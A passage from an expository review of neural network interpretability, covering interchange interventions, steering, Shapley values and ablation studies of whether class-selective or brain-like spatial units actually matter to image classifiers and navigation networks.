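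If the output is still 2024, the swap had no effect on the answer, perhaps because the neuron carries no information about the year, or because other neurons also carry the year and outweigh the change. If the output is "banana" or 1987, the neuron affects the answer but did not pass on the year 2000. In an ablation study, both wrong answers would be evidence that the neuron matters, but here they are evidence against the description, which predicted 2001.

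The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base–source pairs on which the prediction comes true:

IIA = number of pairs with the predicted output / number of pairs tested

If 12 of 200 pairs give the predicted year, the IIA is 6 per cent. The two inputs in each pair should have different correct answers, because otherwise a neuron with no influence would pass. An intervention that merely disrupts the model will rarely produce exactly 2001 by chance, but it will often produce the predicted answer in a task with only two possible answers.

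Huang and colleagues therefore compare the neurons that fit a description with randomly chosen neurons. They also test groups, since a concept may depend on many neurons. For a measure they call IIA@K, they rank a layer's neurons by how confidently each can be assigned to a concept from its description, swap the top K per cent together and calculate the IIA. They repeat this with a random K per cent, and with the K per cent whose activations best separate the concept's tokens from other tokens. If the descriptions are useful, the neurons chosen from them should at least have a higher IIA than the random ones.

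The test can only detect information that differs between the base and the source. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can locate the parts of a model that distinguish the two people. It cannot locate a part that signals that the answer is a country, because that part's activation would be the same on both prompts. In the year example, a neuron that makes the model produce a number would likewise fail the test, even if the model could not answer without it.

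### Steering

To steer a model, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, clamp the activation, which means that they hold it at a high value m on every token:

steered output = M(x; a ← m)

Researchers force a neuron's activation high while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then check whether the text matches the neuron's description. If the description is "war", the model should produce text about war. They run the same test on features, which are other directions in activation space, found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder.

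The same value of m can have very different effects on different neurons. It may hardly affect the text with one neuron and reduce it to nonsense with another. A comparison at equal m could then favour one neuron only because the researcher had pushed the model's output further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore match strengths by how much the steering changes the model's predictions. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q over the next token v is

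KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The KL divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the unsteered model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. For each neuron or feature, the researcher looks for the steering strength that produces the same divergence, so that any remaining difference is in what the text is about.

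In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the experimenters find that strength by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible strengths until the divergence is within 10 per cent of the target. They add a fixed amount to the activation rather than clamping it, starting at the last token of the prompt. They use 10 prompts to write a description and 30 different prompts to score it.

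To judge whether steered text fits a feature's description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also steer two randomly chosen features as controls. For each of the three features, they generate 12 texts, using three prompts at four steering strengths. A language model then reads the description and picks the set of texts that matches it, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing. Vague descriptions that fit almost any text, such as "common English words", do poorly on this test because they give the model no reason to prefer one set.

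Steering on arbitrary prompts shows what a neuron can do when forced on, even where it would normally be inactive. *From Input to Output* (2026) intervenes on texts where the feature is already active and records how each token's logit changes. This is closer to a test of the feature's ordinary role, though it can't show how steering with the feature would affect the model on other texts.

### Necessity and sufficiency

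A successful ablation shows that the network needs the neuron's normal activation to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs. Steering tests sufficiency, which means that setting the neuron to some value is enough to produce the behaviour. In the toy network, forcing A to 1 on a picture of a cat makes the network answer "dog", so A's activation is sufficient for that answer as well as necessary for recognising real dogs. In a larger network, a neuron may have only one of these properties, because it works only in combination with others or because others can do the same job.

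Interchange interventions can test whether a neuron's activation is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. They use two similar prompts, one on which the model shows the behaviour and one on which it doesn't. Copying the neuron's activation from the second run into the first tests necessity, because the behaviour should disappear if the model needs the original activation. Copying the activation from the first run into the second tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

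Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these experiments can give opposite answers. In an AND circuit, the behaviour occurs only if units A and B are both active. In an OR circuit, it occurs if either unit is active.

| | Breaking one unit in the working run | Restoring one unit in the failing run |
|---|---|---|
| AND circuit | The behaviour stops | No effect |
| OR circuit | No effect | The behaviour returns |

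In the OR circuit, a researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit mattered. Trained language models contain similar arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda report cases in which other parts of a model take over when someone disables the part that normally performs a task. In one study, the replacements made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so disabling the original part still had a measurable effect, but the part looked much less important than it was.

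### Shapley values

To give redundant units their share of the credit, a researcher can remove them in groups as well as singly. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages what a unit adds to every possible group of other units. If N is the set of all n units and V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working, unit i has the value

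φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S, so each group size counts equally. An equivalent method is to add the units one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much unit i raises performance when it is added.

For an OR circuit with two units, the output is 1 if either A or B is active and 0 if neither is. Removing A alone costs 0, because B still produces the output, and removing B alone also costs 0. Removing both costs 1. There are two possible orders:

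| Order of adding units | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

The two values sum to 1, the full difference between having both units and having neither. Shapley values always have this property. Also, a unit that doesn't change the result in any group has a value of zero, and two units that are interchangeable in every group have equal values.

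Shapley values don't reveal how the units work together, however. In an AND circuit, adding the first unit leaves V unchanged and adding the second raises it by 1, so each unit again has a value of one half. Yet removing either unit lowers V by 1 in the AND circuit and leaves it unchanged in the OR circuit. A researcher who wants to know whether an edit to one neuron will change the output still needs to ablate that neuron alone. The Shapley value also measures only how much a unit contributes to V. To test a description such as "dog neuron", V has to measure something the description is about, such as accuracy on pictures of dogs compared with accuracy on other pictures.

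Calculating the values exactly is impractical for all but the smallest networks. With 20 units, each unit could join 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different groups, and every extra unit doubles that number. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by removing filters from the whole network one at a time in a random order. The fall in performance at each removal is one sample of that filter's contribution, and averaging over many random orders gives an estimate with no systematic error.

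To save time, they stopped measuring once so many filters had been removed that the network no longer worked, and counted the remaining contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100 and continued only with those near the boundary. On a smaller classifier, this reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000 and hardly changed the ranking. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same combination of random sampling and early stopping.

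Ghorbani and Zou calculated the values on half of a set of 50,000 pictures and kept the other half for testing. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. They drew those 20 from the whole network, so the comparison doesn't rule out that removing any filters from certain layers would lower accuracy sharply.

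Shapley values also let researchers compare a unit's activation directly with its contribution. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a 36-unit network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They divided the network's output, rather than a performance score, among the units at every time step, which gave each unit a contribution curve to compare with its activation curve. The two often differed greatly. One unit made a large contribution to the output although its activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Units with very similar activations also had very different contributions, partly because the output layer gave them different weights.

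This network's internal connections were random and only its output weights were trained, so the mismatch may be larger than in a fully trained network. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the output weights after each removal. The contributions they measured therefore reflect what the remaining units could not make up for after retraining, whereas Ghorbani and Zou kept the rest of the network unchanged.

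## Do selective units in image classifiers matter more when removed?

If a unit's selectivity shows how much a classifier relies on it, removing the most selective units should do the most damage. Researchers have tested this prediction since 2018, and their results at first seemed to contradict each other. Much of the conflict arose because they measured damage in different ways and compared units in different layers.

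### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues ran the test in 2018 on three networks. The smallest recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and was fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. The other two were an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The researchers calculated each unit's class selectivity index, held the unit at zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test pictures. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

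Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a unit's selectivity tracks the damage done by removing it. It is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage than removing a less selective one, −1 if it always does less, and 0 if neither tendency prevails. In the MNIST network the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost nothing about damage, and removing many of the highly selective units had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

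The negative relation between selectivity and damage in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers. In the later layers, the two were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes at once. The selectivity index therefore didn't fail merely because it misses units that respond to more than one class.

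They also compared selectivity with the size of a filter's weights. Engineers who shrink networks by deleting filters already knew that filters with small weights are usually safe to remove. If more selective filters were more important, they should tend to have larger weights. Selectivity and weight size were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

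Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. Part of their evidence came from batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. Networks trained with it had less selective units and kept their accuracy better as the researchers removed more units. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. The batch normalisation evidence is weaker than the ablation result, because the technique changes many things about a network besides selectivity. The researchers also cautioned that they had measured only class selectivity. A unit that responds to edges at one angle may be very selective for that feature but have a low class selectivity index.

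### Overall accuracy and single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, and recorded the change in accuracy overall and for each class. The team included David Bau, who had introduced Network Dissection the year before.

The main example is a unit that responds to beds, in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

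Both results hold because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, each with the same number of test pictures. A loss of 23 points in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 23 / 365, or about 0.06 points. The overall drop of 0.2 points corresponds to a net loss of roughly 73 points across all classes, and the two bed-related classes together lost 38.

Averaging over classes hides the damage from removing a unit most when the unit is highly selective. A unit with a selectivity index of 1 is active for only one class, so holding it at zero changes nothing for pictures of any other class. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing such a unit could reduce accuracy on its class to zero and still lower overall accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Removing an unselective unit has no such limit because it can affect every class. The test loss that Morcos and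 colleagues used is also an average over all the test pictures, though it doesn't have the same strict limit. With only ten classes, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging dilutes the damage to one class much less, so it is a weaker explanation for the correlations they found there.

Many units in the same layer of AlexNet behaved like the bed unit. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls caused the largest drop, 50 points on the class "waterfall", and also impaired recognition of fountains and hot springs.

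Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes is bound to turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran the same search after removing random directions instead of units. They obtained these directions by rotating the layer's activations, which made each one a mixture of many units, and removed them one at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

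Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The paper records a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a positive correlation between selectivity and "accuracy drop" means that removing more selective units did less damage.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether a unit's selectivity could predict which class would be hurt most by removing it. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet, giving it each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, and tested it on two other copies. It predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38 per cent of the units, and for 39 per cent when selectivity was replaced with the concepts that Network Dissection matched to each unit. A random guess would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the descriptions contain a good deal of information about the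 units' effects, although the predictions were wrong for about three units in five. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of a neuron's preferred inputs encourage people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's behaviour. The 38 per cent figure suggests that this assumption is a reasonable first guess but needs checking for each unit.

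In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked a class and repeatedly removed the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. The experiment shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that selectivity would have identified them, because the procedure chose units by the damage they did. Removing any one unit did much less damage when the network was trained with dropout, which randomly switched off half the layer's units during training.

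### Comparing units within a layer

Removing units one at a time may also miss the importance of selective units that duplicate one another. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tried to reduce this problem in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least selective, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing neurons in random order. They used fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and averaged results over at least 35 copies of each network.

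They simplified each neuron's activation to a variable T, which is either on or off, and measured selectivity with the KL divergence:

KL selectivity = the largest value, over all classes y, of KL(P(T | y) ‖ P(T))

P(T) is how often the neuron is on and off across all pictures, and P(T | y) is the same for pictures of class y. The score is high when the neuron is on much more or much less often for one class than across all pictures. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for every picture of one class and off for all others scores ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3. A neuron that is on equally often for every class scores 0.

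When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in an MNIST network together by mutual information, removing the least informative first did more harm than removing neurons at random. Removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity first did slightly less harm than random removal, but this advantage did not appear in some other networks, such as those for FashionMNIST. Overall, these results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Within a single layer, however, removing the neurons that scored highest on either measure usually did more harm than random removal, and removing the lowest-scoring ones usually did less. Exceptions included the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective neurons did more harm than random removal.

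The two rankings disagree because layers differ in both selectivity and importance. Neurons in early layers tend to have low selectivity scores, but all the later neurons depend on the general features they supply. Scores are higher in later layers, but many neurons there carry the same information, so removing some of them does little harm. An invented example with four units shows the effect.

| Unit | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
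|---|---|---|
| Early layer, first unit | 0.1 | 10 |
| Early layer, second unit | 0.2 | 12 |
| Late layer, first unit | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late layer, second unit | 0.7 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1, but across all four units it is −0.6. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues argue that it reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues.

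Analysing layers separately only partly explains why Amjad and colleagues found a positive relation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. Morcos and colleagues also analysed layers separately, but they found a negative relation in the early layers and none in the later ones. However, they removed units one at a time, and their convolutional networks used batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity predicted damage less well in networks with batch normalisation and in networks with a different activation function, so their positive result may apply only to some kinds of network.

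Inactive neurons can also make selectivity look like a better predictor of importance than it is. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing the active neurons left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had almost no effect. A neuron that is always off has no selectivity and no influence, so including many of them strengthens the correlation without showing that selectivity predicts which active neurons matter more.

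A measure calculated for one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that matter only together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that are each on half the time, whatever the class. The picture belongs to one class if exactly one neuron is on, and to the other if both or neither are. Each neuron alone has a selectivity of zero and gives no information about the class, but together they determine it.

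The effect of removing selective units also depends on what they are selective for. Amjad and colleagues cite a study by Ukita of filters that respond to edges at particular angles. In early layers, removing the filters most selective for an angle harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite for class selectivity in early layers, so Ukita's result supports their caution about extending their finding from classes to features.

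### Selectivity combined with activity

The selectivity index does not measure how active a unit is overall. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for other classes has an index of 0.5, and so does a unit that averages 0.03 and 0.01. Holding the second unit at zero will usually have less effect, because its activation was close to zero.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, considered both properties in the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they defined a unit's selectivity as the difference between its average activation for that class and for other classes, and its magnitude as its average activation across all images. They divided each layer's units into four equal bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by magnitude, giving 16 equal groups. They removed one group at a time and counted how many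 places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

Hayne and colleagues found that, averaged over layers, removing the group of units with the highest selectivity and highest magnitude did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet, removing this group did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. Its removal from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" among the predicted classes by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases. The damage varied greatly between classes. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered its rank by no more than 60 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, several other groups also mattered.

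The other 15 groups are a good control because they come from the same layer and contain the same number of units. But holding a very active unit at zero is a bigger change than zeroing a less active one, so some of the damage may reflect the size of the intervention rather than the unit's role in recognising the class. Mean ablation would help to separate these two effects.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from each group's activations. The probes did well with the groups most selective for the class, but also with groups that responded less to it than to other classes. Removing the latter groups did not impair the network's recognition of the class. Like unit B in the toy network, these groups contained information about the class that the network did not need from them.

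### Does a network need to learn selective units?

All these experiments remove units from a network whose training assumed that they would be there. They test whether a trained network uses its selective units. They can't test whether a network must learn selective units to classify well, because a different set of weights might do the same job without them. To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training. They added one term to the loss:

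loss = −Σ y_c × log(ŷ_c) − α × μ_SI

The first part is the usual classification loss, summed over the classes. Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the added term, μ_SI is the network's average selectivity index. The researchers averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify anything.

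Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If α is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down. If α is positive, selectivity lowers the loss, so training pushes it up. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of α, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
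|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16-type network, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16-type network, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About 1 point lower |

Even the weakest reward for higher selectivity that the researchers tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the reward with α = 5 lowered it to about 25 per cent.

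A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose unit P outputs 3 for dogs and 2 for everything else, while unit Q always outputs 2. Their selectivity indices are 0.2 and 0, but P − Q is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, so the next layer can get a perfectly selective signal by subtracting. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty became stronger, so the networks had not simply moved all their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, which suggests that selective combinations remained near the output.

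They also compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a measure of similarity that isn't affected by rotating a layer's activations or adding a constant to them. At all but the weakest setting, penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. Adding constants to the activations would have lowered the selectivity index without removing any information, but it wouldn't have produced this difference, so the penalty must have done more than that.

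These experiments are strong evidence that convolutional classifiers can perform well on such collections with much less selective units than they normally learn. They don't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units. A classifier may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another classifier can recognise them without one. An engineer editing an existing network needs to know about that network's units, so ablation is still the relevant test.

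### Selectivity at the start of training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective units if they don't need them. They tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. During the first epoch, or pass through the training pictures, average selectivity rose sharply in all four of the successive blocks of layers that form the network's main body. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

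Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks, with α at −20. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training, on both training images and new ones. When it began after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. With α at −1, the penalty made little difference even when applied from the start.

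The researchers conclude that selective units are essential early in training. They suggest this may be because the early and late blocks represent images in similar ways at this stage, so selective units in the early blocks might give the later ones a crude shortcut to the right answer. The network could still recover if they removed the penalty on selectivity after a few epochs, but this took more than 20 further epochs.

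Alternatively, any strong additional demand may disrupt learning in the first epoch. Networks also did worse when Ranadive and colleagues strongly rewarded selectivity during the first four epochs, which they interpret as a sign that the network normally learns roughly the right amount of selectivity. Penalizing an unrelated property about as strongly would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

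Their ablation experiments help to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the first three blocks of the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, but in the last block it did more. During the early epochs, removing selective units from the first three blocks was more harmful than it was later, though still less harmful than random removal. Overall accuracy can reveal the importance of selective units here because the researchers remove many of them together. Each unit may matter for only a few classes, but the losses add up as more classes are affected.

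### Neurons that detect noise in radar images

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) extends the question to SARMAE, a model that reconstructs images instead of classifying them. Its inputs are radar images taken from above the Earth, which contain speckle, a grainy pattern that arises when echoes from many small reflectors interfere. SARMAE receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest, and speckle makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the speckle-selective neurons were responsible, correcting them should improve the reconstruction.

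Singh and Krishna found 38 neurons that responded more strongly to speckle than to similar patterns, and 36 of them remained selective when the model saw only part of each image. They ran the model on a clean artificial scene and on the same scene with speckle. In the second run, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with the values from the clean run. This is an interchange intervention, and they measured its success as

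recovery = (r_restored − r_noisy) / (r_clean − r_noisy)

Each r is the average correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. A recovery of 100 per cent would mean the intervention undid all the damage from speckle, and a negative value means it made the reconstruction worse.

Restoring the 36 selective neurons recovered −2.5 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent for 64 other neurons in the first of the encoder's 12 neuron layers. To choose these 64, the researchers multiplied the difference between each neuron's clean and noisy activations by an estimate of how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the reconstruction. They chose the neurons using one set of scenes and measured recovery on another.

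The two sets differ in size, and nearly all the selective neurons are in later layers, so this comparison alone is not quite fair. Another test, in deeper layers, used equal numbers of neurons. Recovery was 18.8 per cent for neurons chosen by their estimated effect and −3.1 per cent for those chosen by selectivity. Random sets of 64 neurons from the first layer recovered between 0.2 and 5.1 per cent.

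The benefit also depended on which scene the activations came from. Singh and Krishna restored the same 64 neurons with clean activations from a different scene, after matching the size of the two interventions. Recovery was −20.2 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for activations from the correct scene.

Correcting the 64 neurons might have worked indirectly, by changing the selective neurons in later layers. To test this, the researchers corrected the 64 while holding the selective neurons at their noisy values. 96.5 per cent of the improvement remained, so most of it did not depend on changes in the selective neurons. Their noisy values still contributed to the output, so the result does not show that these neurons are unused.

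A neuron that detects speckle may carry little information about the scene underneath. Setting it to its clean value while most other activations remain noisy could also make later layers respond as if the image were less noisy than it is, which might explain the slight harm. Selectivity therefore clearly failed as a guide to repair in this model, but the result is weaker evidence about neurons selective for the objects or classes that a model has to recognise.

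Which neurons helped when restored also depended on the task. When Singh and Krishna used SARMAE's encoder to classify land cover, restoring the same 64 neurons did not clearly improve performance. Restoring the whole first layer recovered about 22 per cent of the performance lost to speckle.

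## Do artificial units that resemble brain cells do what their tuning suggests?

Researchers coined labels such as "bed unit" for the particular classifiers they were studying. For networks that deal with space, they often borrow labels from neuroscience instead. Neuroscientists have sorted cells in and around the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, into several types:

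| Type of cell | The cell is active when the animal |
|---|---|
| Place cell | is in a particular part of its surroundings |
| Border cell | is close to a wall or other edge |
| Head-direction cell | faces a particular way |
| Grid cell | is at any of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor |

These are all categories of tuning. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), for example, describe grid cells as cells whose activity correlates with the animal's own position. But the names also suggest a function, since an animal would seem to need cells that signal its position to find its way.

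### From resemblance to function

Artificial networks appeared to confirm that grid cells support path integration, which means working out a position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that walks three metres east and then one metre west, for instance, is two metres east of where it started. In 2018 two teams trained recurrent networks on this task. A recurrent network feeds its activations from each step into the next, so it can keep a running estimate of position. Some units developed grid-like tuning, although nobody had designed them to. As Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) recount in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, this suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) likewise treats such networks as consistent with the theory that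 grid cells emerge from path integration.

The argument is weaker if the same tuning appears in networks trained for something else, or not trained at all. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007, *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*) had already produced place and head-direction units from visual input alone. Their model learned signals that change slowly and are rarely active, and the type of unit that developed depended only on how the simulated animal moved. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023, *NeuroAI*) ask whether path integration is the problem that grid cells solve.

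The argument also assumes that the network uses these units, which can't be established from their tuning alone. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) sorted the units of a navigating agent by their activity. It found that 22.9 per cent responded to the same region across different environments, often near the edges, as boundary cells do. Another 6.4 per cent responded next to a landmark, and 65.8 per cent responded to a combination of location and landmarks. These percentages describe what activates the units, but the agent might reach its goals equally well without any one of these groups.

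### Spatial units in object classifiers

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for spatial cells in networks not designed for navigation. These were image classifiers, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They tested each network untrained, with random weights, and after training on object recognition.

The researchers built a virtual laboratory room and moved an agent around a square area of its floor on a 17-by-17 grid. At each of the 289 points, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees each time. The researchers ran every picture through a classifier, recorded the activations, and applied criteria from earlier studies of spatial cells to them.

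To measure head-direction tuning, they drew an arrow for each of the 24 directions, with a length equal to the unit's average activation in that direction, and averaged the arrows. The arrows cancel out to zero if the unit is equally active in all directions, and don't cancel at all if it is active in only one. For border tuning, they scored the unit for each wall by comparing its average activation near that wall with its average in the middle of the area, and counted it as border-like if its score for any wall was above 0.5. For place tuning, they counted the separate patches of floor where the unit was active, ignoring patches that were very small or covered more than half the area, and noted how active the unit became there.

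Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, and most units showed a mixture of types. Place tuning combined with direction tuning was especially common. Untrained networks contained such units too, because the view changes gradually as the agent moves or turns. Neighbouring positions give similar pictures, and even random weights usually turn similar pictures into similar activations. A unit's activation therefore tends to vary smoothly across the floor, and some units will peak in one patch or along one wall. An untrained network has not learned anything, so meeting the criteria cannot by itself be evidence that a unit serves navigation.

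### Decoding location without the spatial units

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the spatial units were needed to recover the agent's location. They trained a linear regression as a decoder to estimate the agent's coordinates from one layer's activations, and other decoders to estimate its direction and its distance from the nearest wall. After training on only 30 per cent of the locations, the decoders were far more accurate at new locations than random guesses or a fixed guess based on the centre. They also worked on untrained networks, though less well on the untrained VGG-16 than on the trained one.

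The researchers then ranked the units by how strongly they met the criteria for a cell type, excluded the highest-scoring ones and trained a new decoder on the rest. The error barely rose, even when they excluded a large proportion of these units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original decoder raised the error more, but decoding was still possible. Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types are unnecessary for spatial cognition.

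However, this experiment tested the decoder, not the network's own behaviour. The researchers did not silence anything inside the classifier or use its output, a guess about the object in the picture, in the measurement. The result shows that the remaining units encode location, but not which units a network would use to navigate.

Training a new decoder also hides the loss of any unit whose information is available elsewhere. Suppose units P and Q both output the agent's distance from the left wall, and the decoder estimates that distance as

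estimate = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × Q

At a distance of 2 metres, the estimate is 2. Silencing P without changing the weights lowers the estimate to 1. A new decoder trained without P would give Q a weight of 1 and make no error. P therefore seems unnecessary if judged by the retrained decoder's accuracy, but a network with fixed weights would misjudge the distance without it.

### The reviewers' objections

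The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews. In its overall assessment, the journal judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". One reviewer argues that a claim about spatial cognition would require building a network that performs navigation tasks, damaging its tuned units, and testing how well it then performs. The same reviewer finds it unsurprising that a decoder can recover position from many weakly tuned units.

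That reviewer also doubts that the units resemble brain cells closely enough. Most head-direction cells in the brain depend only weakly on the animal's location. When a prominent landmark moves, their preferred directions all shift together, even in cells that respond most when the animal faces away from it. The activity of the classifier's head-direction units varied considerably with location, which suggests that they responded to particular things in view. Its border units may have responded to the sight of a wall from one angle. Only a small minority of its place units were unaffected by direction.

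Other reviewers object that spatial cells in rodents keep their tuning in darkness, when a purely visual model would have no input, and that distinctive features on the walls may have made this room unusually easy. They also point out that the study leaves out grid cells and that the decoders were trained with the correct locations, so the complete system had some spatial guidance.

In their response, Luo and colleagues say they meant the classifiers as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They argue that researchers should rule out this hypothesis before claiming a special role for a new cell type. They defend linear decoding as standard practice in neuroscience and plan further experiments with blurred pictures and different environments.

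The null hypothesis is a good reason not to infer function from these criteria alone. But the case for spatial cells in the brain also rests on experiments that manipulated such cells and observed the effects, as one reviewer notes. The reviewer adds that "place cell" describes where a cell fires and needn't imply a purpose. The stronger claim that spatial units are superfluous still has to be tested in a network that navigates.

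### Silencing units in networks that navigate

Nayebi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2021. They trained recurrent networks to track an agent's position from its velocity. At each step, the networks predicted the activity of simulated place cells, and the researchers estimated the agent's position from the three most active outputs.

To identify grid units, they used a score that tests whether a unit's map of activity repeats in a triangular lattice. They compared the map with shifted copies of itself, which for a grid unit produces a pattern that looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees but not after a turn of 30. If r₆₀ is the correlation between the pattern and a copy turned by 60 degrees, the score is

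grid score = mean(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − mean(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

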